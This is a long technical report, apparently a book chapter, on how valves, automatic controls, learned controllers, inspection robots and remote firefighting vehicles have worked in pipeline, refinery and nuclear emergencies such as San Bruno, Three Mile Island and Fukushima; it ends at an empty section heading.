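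The 2010 San Bruno pipeline rupture began with electrical work at a terminal elsewhere on the system. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Description of the September 9, 2010, San Bruno Gas Transmission Pipe Rupture* explains that a regulating valve lost its signal and opened fully, as designed. A second valve, which needed no electronic signal, then capped the pressure, but the increase was still enough to burst a section of pipe with a defective weld from 1956. Failing open keeps customers supplied, so it is a safe default only if losing the gas supply is more dangerous than excess pressure.

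Downstream of the break, the pressure fell from 386 to 200 pounds per square inch in three minutes. NTSB found that this drop would have been more than enough to trip an automatic shut-off valve at the nearest downstream valve site. An automatic valve upstream would probably have tripped too. But the valves on either side of the break were manual, so closing them depended on people interpreting the readings.

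One operator in the control centre said afterwards that he knew within seven minutes that this pipeline had broken. At 6.55 another operator and a superintendent at the scene still thought the break was in a smaller distribution pipe. Two mechanics had reported to a company yard at 6.35 on their own initiative. They left at 7.06 without waiting for official orders and closed the two manual valves at 7.30 and 7.46, which isolated the break after 95 minutes. The control centre could have closed other valves at a nearby station remotely from the start, but did so only at 7.29.

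A remotely controlled valve saves workers a drive, but someone still has to decide to close it. A PG&E manager told investigators that remote control could have saved about an hour. Automatic valves could have closed while staff were still discussing which pipe had failed.

PG&E had considered such valves in 2006 and dismissed them. In a memorandum, it cited industry references for the claim that most damage occurs in the first 30 seconds, so closing valves sooner would hardly improve safety. This may be right about people beside the break, whom no valve could have saved from the explosion, but it doesn't account for everyone further away. NTSB points out that the long fire kept firefighters out of the area and weakened houses that could have sheltered residents during a shorter fire.

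The National Transportation Safety Board has recommended wider use of automatic and remotely controlled valves for more than 50 years, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024). The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) did not issue a rule until April 2022. PHMSA's *Valve Rule Fact Sheet* says operators must close the valves as soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. The rule applies to most new and entirely replaced onshore pipelines at least 6 inches in diameter. The National Academies' *Pipeline Safety Regulatory Framework* (2024) says manual valves are still acceptable if staff can close them within 30 minutes under the worst conditions, or if the operator shows that automatic and remotely controlled valves are infeasible.

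The 30-minute limit begins when somebody identifies the rupture. If it had begun when one operator at San Bruno knew, within seven minutes, it would have expired 37 minutes after the burst. At 6.53 a colleague told the supervisor at the scene that the centre "absolutely" believed the pipeline had broken. If the limit had begun then, it would have expired at 7.23, 72 minutes after the burst. The law firm Haynes Boone's *PHMSA Rule Aimed at Preventing Releases Will Require Automatic Shut-Off Valves* also criticises the lack of standards for leak-detection equipment, which would do most to shorten the delay in identifying a rupture.

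The rule would not have covered the San Bruno pipe, which was neither new nor entirely replaced. Hall (2020), testifying to the California Senate on the NTSB's behalf, listed the recommendation for valves in populated areas as still open. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026), published in April, proposes to give operators 90 days instead of 14 to get the valves working after a new pipeline enters service. PHMSA expects this change to save the whole industry $20,877 a year.

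Industry's main technical objection is that automatic valves may close when an ordinary pressure change resembles a rupture. Newer models learn the line's normal pressure swings, as NTSB describes, and can alert the control centre when they reach the trip point, so that an operator can prevent an unwanted closure. This puts a human on the loop and should reduce false closures, but operators as confused as those at San Bruno might also hold a valve open during a real rupture. The valve should therefore close unless someone gives a reason to keep it open. For example, PHMSA's rule allows an operator to plan to keep a valve open for longer after showing that closing it would harm public safety.

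At an underground gas store, a valve at the surface may not stop a leak that starts below it. A subsurface safety valve sits inside the well, where hydraulic pressure from the surface holds it open and a spring closes it if that pressure is lost. Southern California Gas removed one from a well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, around 1979 and did not replace it, and state rules did not require one there. In October 2015 the well's steel casing ruptured underground. Crews repeatedly pumped heavy fluid into the well, but the leak continued for almost four months, until a relief well reached it from below. A replacement valve would have worked only if it sat below the break and closed both the central tubing and the space around it inside the casing, since gas flowed through both. It might not have stopped the leak, but nothing else in the well could have done so within minutes.

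### Overruling the automation and standing in for it

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators overruled an automatic system that had responded correctly. On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve had opened to limit the pressure in the cooling circuit and then stuck open. The operators concluded that the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went off, but this meant only that the signal to close it had been sent.

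Coolant kept escaping, and after about two minutes the low pressure started the emergency pumps. Steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the circuit's pressure, and the water level there was rising. The operators had been trained never to let that vessel fill completely. Within about five minutes of the first fault, they had stopped one emergency pump and reduced the flow from the other. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve behind the stuck one, and about half the core melted.

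The half-hour assumption would not have prevented this. It requires a plant that needs no help from operators at first, and Three Mile Island's pumps were already doing what was needed when the crew intervened. Removing the operators' controls would not be sensible either, because emergency pumps can start when they aren't needed or run long enough to cause excess pressure. Plants instead gave operators a direct reading of how close the coolant was to boiling, and written conditions for stopping the pumps. US nuclear standards also require a protective action to run to completion once it begins, unless someone deliberately intervenes.

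An incomplete handover can also do harm. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) cite a 2010 event at Arkansas Nuclear One, where staff did not fully transfer control-rod operation from automatic to manual. Power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The paper argues that the main test for higher automation is whether people and machines can pass control to each other at acceptable risk.

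On 21 June 2019, a corroded pipe elbow burst at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, in a unit that used hydrofluoric acid, whose vapour is highly toxic. The burst released a cloud that was mostly propane. According to CSB's *Fire and Explosions at Philadelphia Energy Solutions Refinery Hydrofluoric Acid Alkylation Unit* (2022), the first alarms led the control-room operator to suspect a loss of flow at one pump. A field operator radioed that the event was bigger, but the message was garbled. The cloud ignited less than two minutes after the release began, and the cameras went black.

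A person had to start the system that drains the acid into a separate drum. The control-room operator started it after a field operator who had escaped the flames radioed the instruction. This was 2 minutes and 21 seconds after the release began, nine seconds inside the refinery's target of 2 minutes and 30 seconds. The system successfully drained about 150 tonnes of acid, but only because the second radio message was clear.

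Water cannons should then have washed acid vapour out of the air. In a common-cause failure, their pumps had lost the control link at ignition and a backup power supply had failed nine seconds later. When the control-room operator tried to start the pumps remotely at 4.12 a.m., they did not respond. A field operator tried to reach them on foot, but the fire had made the area too hot. At 4.22 a vessel burst and threw a 17-tonne fragment across the Schuylkill River. At about 4.39 the shift supervisor went in wearing firefighting gear and started a pump by hand.

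By the refinery's estimate, water spray contained about 38 percent of the acid that escaped. The supervisor did what no automatic system on the site could still do, but only after a 27-minute delay and by entering a unit where a vessel had just exploded. CSB recommends cables and power supplies that can survive a fire, and isolation valves that operators can close remotely. The refinery had no such valves on the large stores of fuel feeding the flame. CSB concludes that the flame from the broken elbow hit the vessel until it burst, twenty minutes after ignition. An automatic valve would have had a good chance of preventing the rupture.

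Together, the two accidents suggest that a protective action should be easy to start and take deliberate effort to stop. Manual start controls also have to be where a person can reach them during the fire they are meant for.

### Learned controllers

Fixed logic is trusted with automatic shutdown largely because people can check it. Two-out-of-three voting, for example, has three yes-or-no inputs, so an engineer can test all eight combinations. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training data rather than written rules. Its inputs may be hundreds of continuous measurements or a camera image, with so many possible combinations that testers can only try a sample.

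The rarer failures must be, the more tests it takes to show that a system is reliable enough. If a system handles n demands without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of demands. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands, they therefore need about 30,000 demands without a failure. The tests must also resemble real emergencies, and any plant has few records of those.

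Mascherona and colleagues list the inability to adapt to unforeseen situations among the weaknesses of current narrow AI. Fixed logic cannot adapt at all, so this weakness alone is a poor reason to prefer it. Its advantage is that engineers can work out beforehand what it will do in a situation nobody foresaw, which they can't do for most learned controllers.

The attraction of learned controllers is their speed. Niwa, Terabe and Washio (1999) argued in *Autonomous Recovery Execution in Nuclear Power Plant by the Agent* that operators under strong time pressure could hardly make optimal decisions, and proposed a software agent to carry out recovery actions. In *Analysis of Tasks in Autonomous Systems*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated reactor start-ups 100,000 times under conventional and autonomous operation. They report that human errors were 15 to 70 times more likely in the conventional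 plant and that its tasks took 10 to 80 times longer.

Park and colleagues' results are weaker than they first appear. In one of the three error comparisons, the ratio was only 3.5. The error rates for the autonomous plant correspond to six to nine failures in 100,000 trials, too few for a precise ratio. Park and colleagues warn that the input data came from existing plants. They add that autonomy may create new errors, such as an operator omitting a task because they believe the machine is still in charge.

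Bye, who works on the Halden research project in Norway, thinks the safety systems are not ready for AI. The nuclear industry has been sceptical of using even ordinary digital electronics in them, and has relied on diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods, which prove mathematically that logic meets its specification. Bye observes that an AI developer may be pleased with 94 percent correct answers, but nuclear control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

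Bye is more hopeful about learned controllers outside the safety system, if designers confine them. His example is a controller that learned to regulate a tank's level at a chemical plant where a conventional controller could not be used. Such a controller has few inputs and outputs, so engineers can test it thoroughly for that one job. A separate safety system deals with the consequences if it fails. Bye also cites R. Winther's proposal on whether plants can use AI safely even if the AI itself is unsafe. The safety claim would then rest on the conventional equipment around the AI.

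Suppose the learned controller would overfill the tank once a year, and a separate level switch closes the inlet valve with the PFDavg of 0.0044 calculated earlier. The tank then overflows about once in 228 years, and this estimate doesn't require knowing why the controller failed. It holds only if the controller and the switch fail independently. If they share a level sensor, one wrong reading can make both fail. The controller must also be unable to change the switch's settings. The switch protects only against overfilling, not against other harms the designers did not think to limit.

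Maintenance decisions can also undermine independence. Bye warns of hidden links between maintenance work and the safety of a running plant. If software recommended testing the inlet valve every two years instead of every year, and the engineers agreed, PFDavg would double even though nobody had changed the controller or the switch.

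## Scouting and measuring with drones and ground robots

A fixed gas detector measures the air at one point, which is enough to trigger a valve closure. Responders also need to know where the leak is, how hot the steel has become and how long a crew could work nearby. To find out, a drone or ground robot has to get in, track its position, take readings and send them back. Software now handles much of the recording, but people still do most of the driving in damaged buildings and nearly all of the work of interpreting the readings.

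### Finding the way

Satellite navigation rarely works indoors, so a robot there has to map its surroundings while working out its own position. It estimates each movement from its wheels or motion sensors, then corrects the estimate by matching new laser scans or camera images with the map so far. Small errors accumulate, and if the estimate drifts by 1 percent of the distance travelled, it is wrong by a metre after 100 metres and the robot may report a leak at the wrong valve. Software can remove much of the drift when the robot returns to a place already on its map. Smoke and fog make the matching harder because they scatter the laser light and hide the walls.

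Inspection robots already navigate without a driver at working plants. Four-legged machines such as ANYbotics' ANYmal and Boston Dynamics' Spot can walk a stored route, photograph gauges, record temperatures and return to a charging dock. Spot has also surveyed contaminated areas at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. ANYbotics sells a version of its robot certified for areas where explosive gas may occur in normal operation. At a leaking gas site, this certification matters more than autonomy because an ordinary motor or battery could ignite the gas.

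A stored route is useful only while the building still matches the map. In trials such as the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition, robots have explored unfamiliar tunnels largely by themselves. *TU Graz Develops Navigation System for Underground Rescue Teams* (Schoklitsch, 2026) describes tunnel tests of a system that helps rescuers find their position without light, satellite signals or outside communication. Such systems are hard to move from trials into emergencies, partly because engineers have not settled how to show that an autonomous machine will behave safely in a complex environment, as Farrell and colleagues observe.

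### Measuring gas and heat

Many gas sensors respond slowly. Suppose a sensor takes 15 seconds to reach 90 percent of the true value, and a robot carries it through a plume five metres wide at one metre a second. After t seconds in the gas, the sensor shows this fraction of the true concentration:

1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is about 6.5 seconds, so the reading reaches only 54 percent of the true value before the robot leaves the plume. Gas at 40 percent of the lowest flammable concentration would register as about 21 percent. The robot has to slow down or stop to get a reliable figure. A drone's rotors also dilute the gas by pushing cleaner air down into it.

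Laser instruments are faster and work from a distance, but many measure the total gas along the beam. Methane at 50,000 parts per million over one metre gives the same reading as 5,000 parts per million over ten metres, but only the first cloud can burn. An operator can tell them apart by aiming a second beam from another angle or sending in a sensor that measures at one point.

Thermal cameras can see through much smoke, but they only estimate a surface's temperature from the infrared radiation leaving it. Polished metal emits little infrared and reflects it well, so a jet fire reflected in a tank's aluminium cladding can look like a second fire, while hot cladding can look cool. Software that searches for hot spots can also wrongly flag engine exhausts and sunlit walls. Moving the camera sideways often reveals a reflection, because the reflection shifts across the surface while a real hot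 spot stays in place.

In most systems now in use, the operator decides what to examine closely, but researchers are beginning to automate that choice in trials. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a sensor system that first picked out drums and patches of powder or liquid, then analysed them by laser from a few metres away, according to its *On board drones or rovers* (2026).

### PackBot and Quince at Fukushima

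Robots began surveying the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi on 17 April 2011, more than five weeks after the tsunami. The early response was often chaotic, according to *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima* (Asama, 2021). The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could not keep track of which robots were available, and the robots' makers did not fully understand what TEPCO needed. Germany and France had already set up nuclear emergency organisations, in 1977 and 1988, with trained robot operators who could reach an accident within 24 hours.

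The first two machines were PackBots, small tracked robots from the US company iRobot. They measured 10 to 49 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation an hour in Unit 1 and 28 to 57 in Unit 3, according to World Nuclear News' *Robots investigate Fukushima reactors*. At the highest reading in Unit 3, a worker would have reached Japan's temporary dose limit of 250 mSv in under four and a half hours. The air contained about 21 percent oxygen, enough for people to enter. TEPCO planned to use the readings to decide what work workers could do inside.

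The robots could see little in Unit 2 because the cooling water had made the air so humid that a PackBot's camera fogged up, according to Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear*.

The April readings also did not cover every danger in Unit 3. In November, PackBots recorded about 1,300 mSv an hour near a rail on the first floor, according to TEPCO's *Airborne Radiation Dose Measured by Robot at 1st floor of Reactor Buildings* (2011). A worker there would have received 250 mSv in less than 12 minutes. Even when a survey finds tolerable radiation along the robot's path, other parts of the floor may be dangerous.

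Quince, a 26-kilogram Japanese rescue robot that could climb stairs, reached the plant in June. *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team first tested whether the robot's commercial electronics would survive the radiation. Gamma-ray tests indicated that they would last more than 100 hours at 0.1 grays an hour, or about 10 grays in total. A gray measures absorbed radiation, and for gamma rays it corresponds to roughly 1,000 mSv. The team then tested the radio at Hamaoka, a similar nuclear plant, and fitted a cable because the radio would not work reliably inside the buildings.

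Reactor buildings block radio because thick concrete absorbs the signal and steel reflects it. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts the signal's power to a tenth. If a link has 30 decibels to spare and each wall causes a loss of 12, the link works behind two walls and fails behind the third. A driver may therefore have a clear picture and lose it when the robot turns one more corner.

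A cable avoids this problem but can catch on debris. On 24 June, Quince failed to sample the water in a basement and install a level gauge there. It surveyed the third floor of Unit 2 on 8 July and finished surveying the fifth floor on 20 October. Its cable snagged on the way down, and the robot was still stranded on the third floor when Nuclear Engineering International described it in August 2012.

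Its two successors had an automatic cable winder with a camera on it so the driver could watch for trouble. To measure radiation, the engineers mounted an ordinary digital dosimeter on the robot and pointed another camera at its display. They also added a button that recorded every sensor at once, because they expected novices to drive.

### Later robots at Fukushima

*Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi* (Asama, 2024) lists communication failures, operator errors and radiation as the direct causes of the robots' failures. Asama adds that many of the robots were prototypes and that nobody knew the environment beforehand. The slides also report a radiation test in which four cameras of the same model failed at doses between 141 and 224 grays, so a camera's stated tolerance is only a rough guide to when it will fail. During the test, software combined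 the four images into a view from above and kept producing it with fewer cameras after each failure.

Operators can also retire a machine before radiation destroys it. A 2026 progress report from METI, Japan's economy ministry, described the replacement of an underwater robot whose accumulated dose was approaching its limit.

The later missions had mixed results. In November 2013 an underwater robot found contaminated water leaking from a containment vessel, the sealed structure around a reactor, after earlier robots had searched for such leaks without success. *Fukushima fuel removal quest leaves trail of dead robots* (Kirkpatrick, 2017) reports that a robot looking for melted fuel in 2017 lasted less than a day. In August 2024 an attempt to collect a fuel sample stopped because workers had arranged the pipes for pushing the robot inside in the wrong order. A failed video feed halted the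 same mission again in September, according to ABC News' *A glitch halts again Telesco the robot's attempt to get a sample*.

In March 2026, TEPCO sent 95-gram drones, flown remotely by people, through a 14-centimetre-wide opening into Unit 3's containment vessel. The Japan News' *Inspection via Micro-Drones Begins at Fukushima No. 1 Nuclear Plant* (2026) reports that equipment problems had delayed the survey since December. TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026) reports 21 flights in 11 days without a crash, although fog cut visibility to about three metres. Warming the lenses before take-off and coating them with a repellent greatly reduced the fogging that had defeated the PackBot.

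Radio reception still limited the survey. The first flights in each new area tested how far the signal reached, and the drones could not explore the southeast side at all. Reception was poorer than in the undamaged Unit 5, probably because water in the vessel absorbed the signal.

After the flights, software built the map by comparing images of the same objects taken from different positions. In a follow-up published in August under the same title, TEPCO used the map to measure things that had been uncertain on video. A structure that had looked like the bottom of the reactor vessel matched the plant's drawings in position and thickness. One drone had climbed to about 9.4 metres, above the bottom of the vessel at about 9 metres, so it had probably flown inside the reactor. The map also showed that a piece of concrete about 10 by 5 centimetres was missing from the wall that supports the vessel.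 TEPCO thinks this hardly weakens the wall, but plans to look again.

The analysts also used the cameras to estimate radiation. Gamma rays striking a camera's sensor make white specks in the picture, and the number of specks is proportional to the dose rate. The analysts used a measurement of about 0.6 grays an hour near the entrance as a reference point and estimated up to 7.5 grays an hour elsewhere. In tests with cobalt and caesium, this method was accurate to about 20 percent. Other radioactive materials, or glare from the lights, could make the errors larger.

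At 7.5 grays an hour, a person would probably receive a fatal dose within an hour. A drone on a ten-minute flight would absorb 1.25 grays, a small part of the 200 grays it could tolerate. Its 13-minute battery and its radio limited it much more than radiation did.

TEPCO plans another drone survey with a stronger radio. On 2 October 2026 it also began sending a robotic arm into Unit 2 to collect images and three-dimensional data, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*. Autonomous robots will take longer to arrive. In a Korean report citing the newspaper Nikkei, Kim Hyo-jin (2026) wrote that the Japanese government and TEPCO intended to set up a consortium by the end of the year to discuss how to use them.

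### Robots for fire services

Unlike TEPCO, which could spend five months studying its footage, a fire commander may have five minutes. A simple reading that arrives immediately can therefore be more useful than a detailed map.

Firefighters at a chemical leak have to put on protective suits before they can take a first measurement. *Four-Legged Detection Robots for Safe Firefighting Operations* (2026), from Graz University of Technology, describes a four-legged robot that the university designed with Austrian fire services. It goes in while the firefighters are dressing and sends back gas readings with a camera image. A person drives it by remote control. It carries measuring devices that fire services already use, and needs neither satellite navigation nor an outside communication network.

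Fire crews tested the robot in large hazardous-materials drills, and its developers call the results extremely promising. The university's announcement gives no figures for measurement errors, radio range or failed runs, so it is hard to say how much better the robot is than a crew. The developers acknowledge that fire services' measuring devices need better digital connections and that affordable walking robots need a higher protection class. A representative of Austria's fire service association said he would send the robot in first if a real incident happened tomorrow.

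The project is unusual because it includes operating procedures and training as well as a machine. Edlinger, Steinbauer-Wagner and colleagues (2026) write in *Close the Valley of Death* that field-ready robots for detecting hazardous substances are rare. Other fire services are at an earlier stage. San Bernardino County (2026) announced in June that its new robot dog could map buildings and check for toxic or explosive air before firefighters entered. In August the Jožef Stefan Institute (2026) and a Slovenian fire brigade tested a robot dog that inspected buildings with a thermal camera. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Robots practice for nuclear emergencies* reports that organisers of a European robot trial for such emergencies saw much better performances in 2025 than in 2017, but that there was still "a long way to go".

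### Recognising burnt and broken things

Image-recognition software learns from examples, and most available pictures of pumps and valves show them clean and intact. After a fire, the paint is gone, a handwheel may have melted and fallen insulation may cover the pipe. The software may then fail to recognise the valve or confidently label it as something else. Engineers can also train it on artificial images of damage, but these help only if the damage looks realistic.

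Researchers training a wildfire robot called Byte face a similar shortage. One of them said in The Star's *Meet Byte, the AI robot learning to battle wildfires* (2025) that the robot's software "has no template for solutions" and cannot determine whether to put out a flame or how far away to stay. The team is building virtual forests to train it in. Trees are easy to construct from satellite images, but undergrowth is much harder to model.

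People have trouble identifying damaged objects too. TEPCO's engineers used photographs from Unit 5 to identify fallen parts in Unit 3, and marked every name in their report as an assumption. They had the advantage of knowing what should have been there and could say when they were unsure. An operator with the plant's drawings can do the same with a scouting robot's pictures, provided the robot sends the original picture along with the software's label.

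### When to confirm an alarm

Suppose a robot's leak detector detects 95 percent of real leaks and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of checks where there is no leak. Suppose also that on routine patrol, one check in 10,000 encounters a leak. A million checks would then include 100 leaks, of which the detector would find 95. The other 999,900 checks would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 1 percent, would be real.

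Now the same robot goes to a pump where the pressure has fallen and a worker has smelled gas, so the chance of a leak is already 50 percent. In 1,000 such visits, the detector would give 475 correct alarms and 5 false ones, so about 99 percent of its alarms would be real, although the detector has not changed.

| Chance of a leak before the check | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of a leak despite no alarm |
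|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 percent | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 49 percent | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 99 percent | About 1 in 21 |

The last column matters when a commander wants to send people in. At the suspect pump, the chance of a leak is still nearly 5 percent after a clear reading, so the crew should keep its breathing apparatus on and take more readings.

If a second detector of this quality also raises an alarm on routine patrol, the chance of a real leak rises from about 1 percent to 47 percent. That figure assumes the detectors' errors are independent, but steam could fool two infrared detectors of the same type. A person confirming an alarm also needs separate evidence, such as a different instrument or a view from the other side of the pump, because looking again at the same fogged picture adds little.

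Whether to wait for that evidence depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, D the extra harm from waiting if it is real, and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. If checking would reveal the truth and costs nothing except time, acting immediately is better when

p · D > (1 − p) · F

For the patrol alarm, immediate shutdown is therefore justified only if delay would cost at least 105 times as much as a false alarm. If a needless shutdown costs €50,000, waiting is reasonable unless it risks more than about €5.3 million of harm. A small leak at an isolated flange in the open air may well risk less than that, so a person should check it first. At the suspect pump, a delay costing just over €500 would justify shutting down immediately.

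An alarm for a large release beside LPG spheres can justify immediate action even when it is probably false. At San Juanico, a drone that took five minutes to arrive and look would have used at least half the time before the gas ignited.

The operator can respond to an alarm in stages. Stopping the pump, closing the valve and keeping people away are usually reversible, so the operator can do these immediately, while the robot goes to look. Evacuating a neighbourhood or cutting off gas to a town is far more disruptive if the alarm is false, and should wait for confirmation unless the gas cloud could ignite first.

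## Fighting the fire with remote-controlled vehicles

Once responders know what is burning and what the flame is heating, a remote-controlled vehicle can bring a water cannon closer than a crew could safely work. Its operator decides where to drive, where to aim and which extinguishing agent to use, while the incident commander decides whether to attack the fire. Some vehicles now drive themselves to a chosen spot, and a few research machines aim by themselves. The choice of agent and the decision to attack often depend on facts the cameras can't show, such as whether an upstream valve has closed.

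### Water, hose and radio

The Los Angeles Fire Department (LAFD) has used a tracked vehicle called the Thermite RS3 since October 2020. It is about 2.1 metres long and weighs 1.6 tonnes, and its diesel engine can run for 20 hours without refuelling. Its cannon can throw 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 litres) of water a minute and reach 90 metres, according to LAFD (2020). That is 570 cubic metres an hour, about 70 percent of what the whole fire-water network at Feyzin could deliver. On a weak network, using such a vehicle on one sphere could leave too little water for the fixed sprays on the others.

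Most firefighting robots trail a supply hose, as Wildfire Today notes. According to Petrillo's *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations*, the RS3 has seven 2½-inch hose inlets. If crews connect a 50-metre line to each, the water in the lines weighs about 1.1 tonnes, which the vehicle has to drag over debris and around corners.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *FIREFIGHTING ROBOT SYSTEM* describes a Japanese system that lays its hose before filling it. The cannon vehicle stays at its firing position while a second vehicle drives back to the water source, laying up to 300 metres of hose behind it. The hose is 150 millimetres in diameter, according to Yokkaichi City's *消防ロボットシステムを構成する単体ロボット*, so 300 metres of it holds 5.3 tonnes of water. Once the hose is full, the cannon vehicle can hardly move, which makes a badly chosen position hard to correct.

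The Croatian manufacturer DOK-ING puts tanks on the vehicle instead. Its MVF-5 carries 1,800 litres of water and 600 litres of foam, according to ASME's *Robotic Firefighting Vehicles*. At a modest 1,000 litres a minute, the water would last less than two minutes.

The cannon also pushes the vehicle backwards with a force of

F = Q · √(2ρp)

Here Q is the flow in cubic metres a second, ρ is the density of water and p is the pressure at the nozzle. At the RS3's full flow and a typical pressure of 700 kilopascals, F is about 5,900 newtons, or the weight of 600 kilograms. A light robot would slide or tip over, so a powerful cannon needs a low, wide and heavy vehicle.

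Some vehicles spray themselves with water to stay cool. Popular Science's *Autonomous firefighting robot can drive straight into a 1,000 degree blaze* reports that Hyundai's six-wheeled firefighting vehicle keeps its surface at 50 to 60 °C in surroundings above 540 °C, while Fox News puts the limit at about 800 °C. These figures are best treated as the maker's claims, and without an exposure time they don't show how long the vehicle can withstand the heat. The principle is sound, however. If 4.5 square metres of a vehicle face a fire delivering 20 kilowatts per square metre, the vehicle receives 90 kilowatts, which about half a litre of water per second can carry away by warming 40 degrees. If the same hose supplies the cooling spray and the water cannon, a burst would stop both.

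The operator works from video, which comes from cameras facing forwards and backwards on the RS3 and from an ordinary and a thermal camera on its cannon. Route Fifty (2020) gives the vehicle's control range as 500 metres, but Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* has operators working from 900 feet (about 270 metres). For a smaller Rosenbauer vehicle, Petrillo gives a range of 700 feet for steering commands but only 350 feet for video, so beyond 350 feet the operator can still drive the vehicle but cannot see where it is going. If the video is delayed by half a second, an RS3 travelling at its top speed of 8 miles an hour has moved 1.8 metres by the time the operator sees the picture.

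### Where to drive

Operators steer the RS3 the whole way. After the earthquake of March 2011, fires at petrochemical plants in Ichihara were too hot for firefighters to reach, so Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency wanted a more autonomous system. It spent five years and ¥1.38 billion on one, according to Firehouse's *Japan's First Firefighting Robots Deployed at Oil Refinery*. The system, called Scrum Force, went to Ichihara's fire department in 2019 and consists of a scouting drone, a scouting ground vehicle, a hose layer and a water cannon.

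The drone can navigate by satellite, but steel structures at a petrochemical plant block the signal on the ground. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says engineers therefore drive a robot around the plant beforehand to make a laser map. During a fire, the vehicles compare new laser scans with this map to work out where they are. The ministry says this sometimes fails and that estimates from wheel and motion sensors are less accurate, so the vehicles switch between the three methods. Like an inspection robot's stored route, the map is of little use after an explosion has moved the pipes.

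Descriptions of the system's autonomy differ. *消防ロボットシステム スクラムフォース*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, describes a water cannon that finds the best position and sprays automatically, under the crew's judgement and instructions. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the maker, describes a cannon that drives itself to a position designated on a map, and says operators can change the spray angle and pattern remotely. By the maker's description, the driving is supervised autonomy, but people still make most decisions about spraying.

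According to Mitsubishi, the cannon can also work in radiant heat of 20 kilowatts per square metre. That is four times the planning limit for a crew in protective clothing, so in principle the vehicle can stand half as far from the fire as a crew. For the propane jet of 10 kilograms a second calculated earlier, the distance falls from 47 metres to about 23. JSME's *A firefighting robot system that can be applied to large-scale fires* calls the system the first of its kind in Japan and perhaps the world, but this is the developers' own assessment. The demonstration at a refinery was also less demanding than a real fire there would be.

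The Japan Times (2024) reported that the agency next planned to give emergency teams nationwide simpler machines, remotely operated water-cannon robots. A tsunami warning had delayed firefighting in the city of Wajima after the earthquake of 1 January 2024. Remote-controlled vehicles can work during such a warning and do not need a laser map of every town.

Hyundai's vehicle scans the terrain to help guide itself around hazards. The company has given two to South Korean fire stations and promised two more. Fox News reports that one was used at a factory fire in North Chungcheong Province, but gives no details of how it performed.

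Some fires are also too dangerous for a remote-controlled vehicle to enter. In November 2023, the RS3 could not safely enter a burning storage area under a Los Angeles freeway, so firefighters first fought the flames with hand-held hoses for several hours. This account, from Howe & Howe's *Thermite® RS3 Assists Interior Fire Fight on Los Angeles Freeway* (2023), deserves some trust because the manufacturer is reporting a limitation of its own product.

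### Where to aim

At an LPG site, operators should usually aim the water at the dry steel above the liquid rather than at the flame. US crews commonly plan on at least 500 gallons (1,900 litres) a minute for each point where flame touches a tank. An operator looking along the jet may see only spray and steam, so Scrum Force's aerial and ground scouts check whether the water is hitting its target and send that information to the cannon.

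To aim automatically, a machine has to find the target, estimate its distance, predict the path of the water and correct the aim based on where the water lands. Wind can bend the jet. Steam can also hide the hot steel from the thermal camera, so the software may wrongly register the tank as cooled.

A robot from a student project coordinated by Giuseppe Loianno of New York University performed the basic sequence in a 2020 robotics contest. It stopped in a doorway, scanned the walls for heat, aimed a nozzle on a jointed arm and sprayed in a grid pattern over the hot spot. Loianno estimated that such a machine would cost $40,000 to $50,000, compared with $300,000 for the RS3. But the robot had not been used on a real fire, and a room with a level floor and one heat source is much simpler than a pumping area full of burning pipes.

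Researchers at Griffith University in Australia tried to automate the teamwork as well. ASME's *Blaze-Battling Bots Ahead* describes how they used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. The software first learned to drive one vehicle, then to steer several around each other, and finally to fight fires as a team. The researchers reported a 99.67 percent success rate in reaching and extinguishing two fires.

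Only one of those vehicles was real. The other vehicles and the fires were simulated, so the result is evidence of coordination and navigation, but not of putting out fires with water. The real vehicle also drove worse outside the simulator, avoiding tall grass it could have crossed and trying to drive over concrete pillars. The team fixed both faults by remounting and reconfiguring the sensors, and plans to test several real vehicles next.

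Drills use real equipment but often less autonomy. China's fourth national contest in hazardous-chemical rescue opened in Puyang on 13 October 2026, and for the first time included an optional event on fighting a crude-oil tank fire with drones and robots. Wang and Liu (2026), in *视频丨无人机+消防机器人协同作战，原油储罐火灾这样处置*, quote a judge as saying that the event tests competitors' skill in controlling the machines. Competitors scout by drone, then send in a robot with foam, and nobody approaches the tank. DEEP Robotics (2026), a maker of four-legged robots, lists drills and competition wins under the heading of field validation. Such events can show that crews and machines work together, but the organisers plan the fires in advance.

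The Griffith experiment also shows a difficulty that better sensors would not solve. Success in the experiment meant putting out the fire. At a leaking gas pipe, success may instead mean keeping a nearby tank cool while the flame continues to burn, and software that has learned to put out every flame would do the wrong thing.

### Which agent to use

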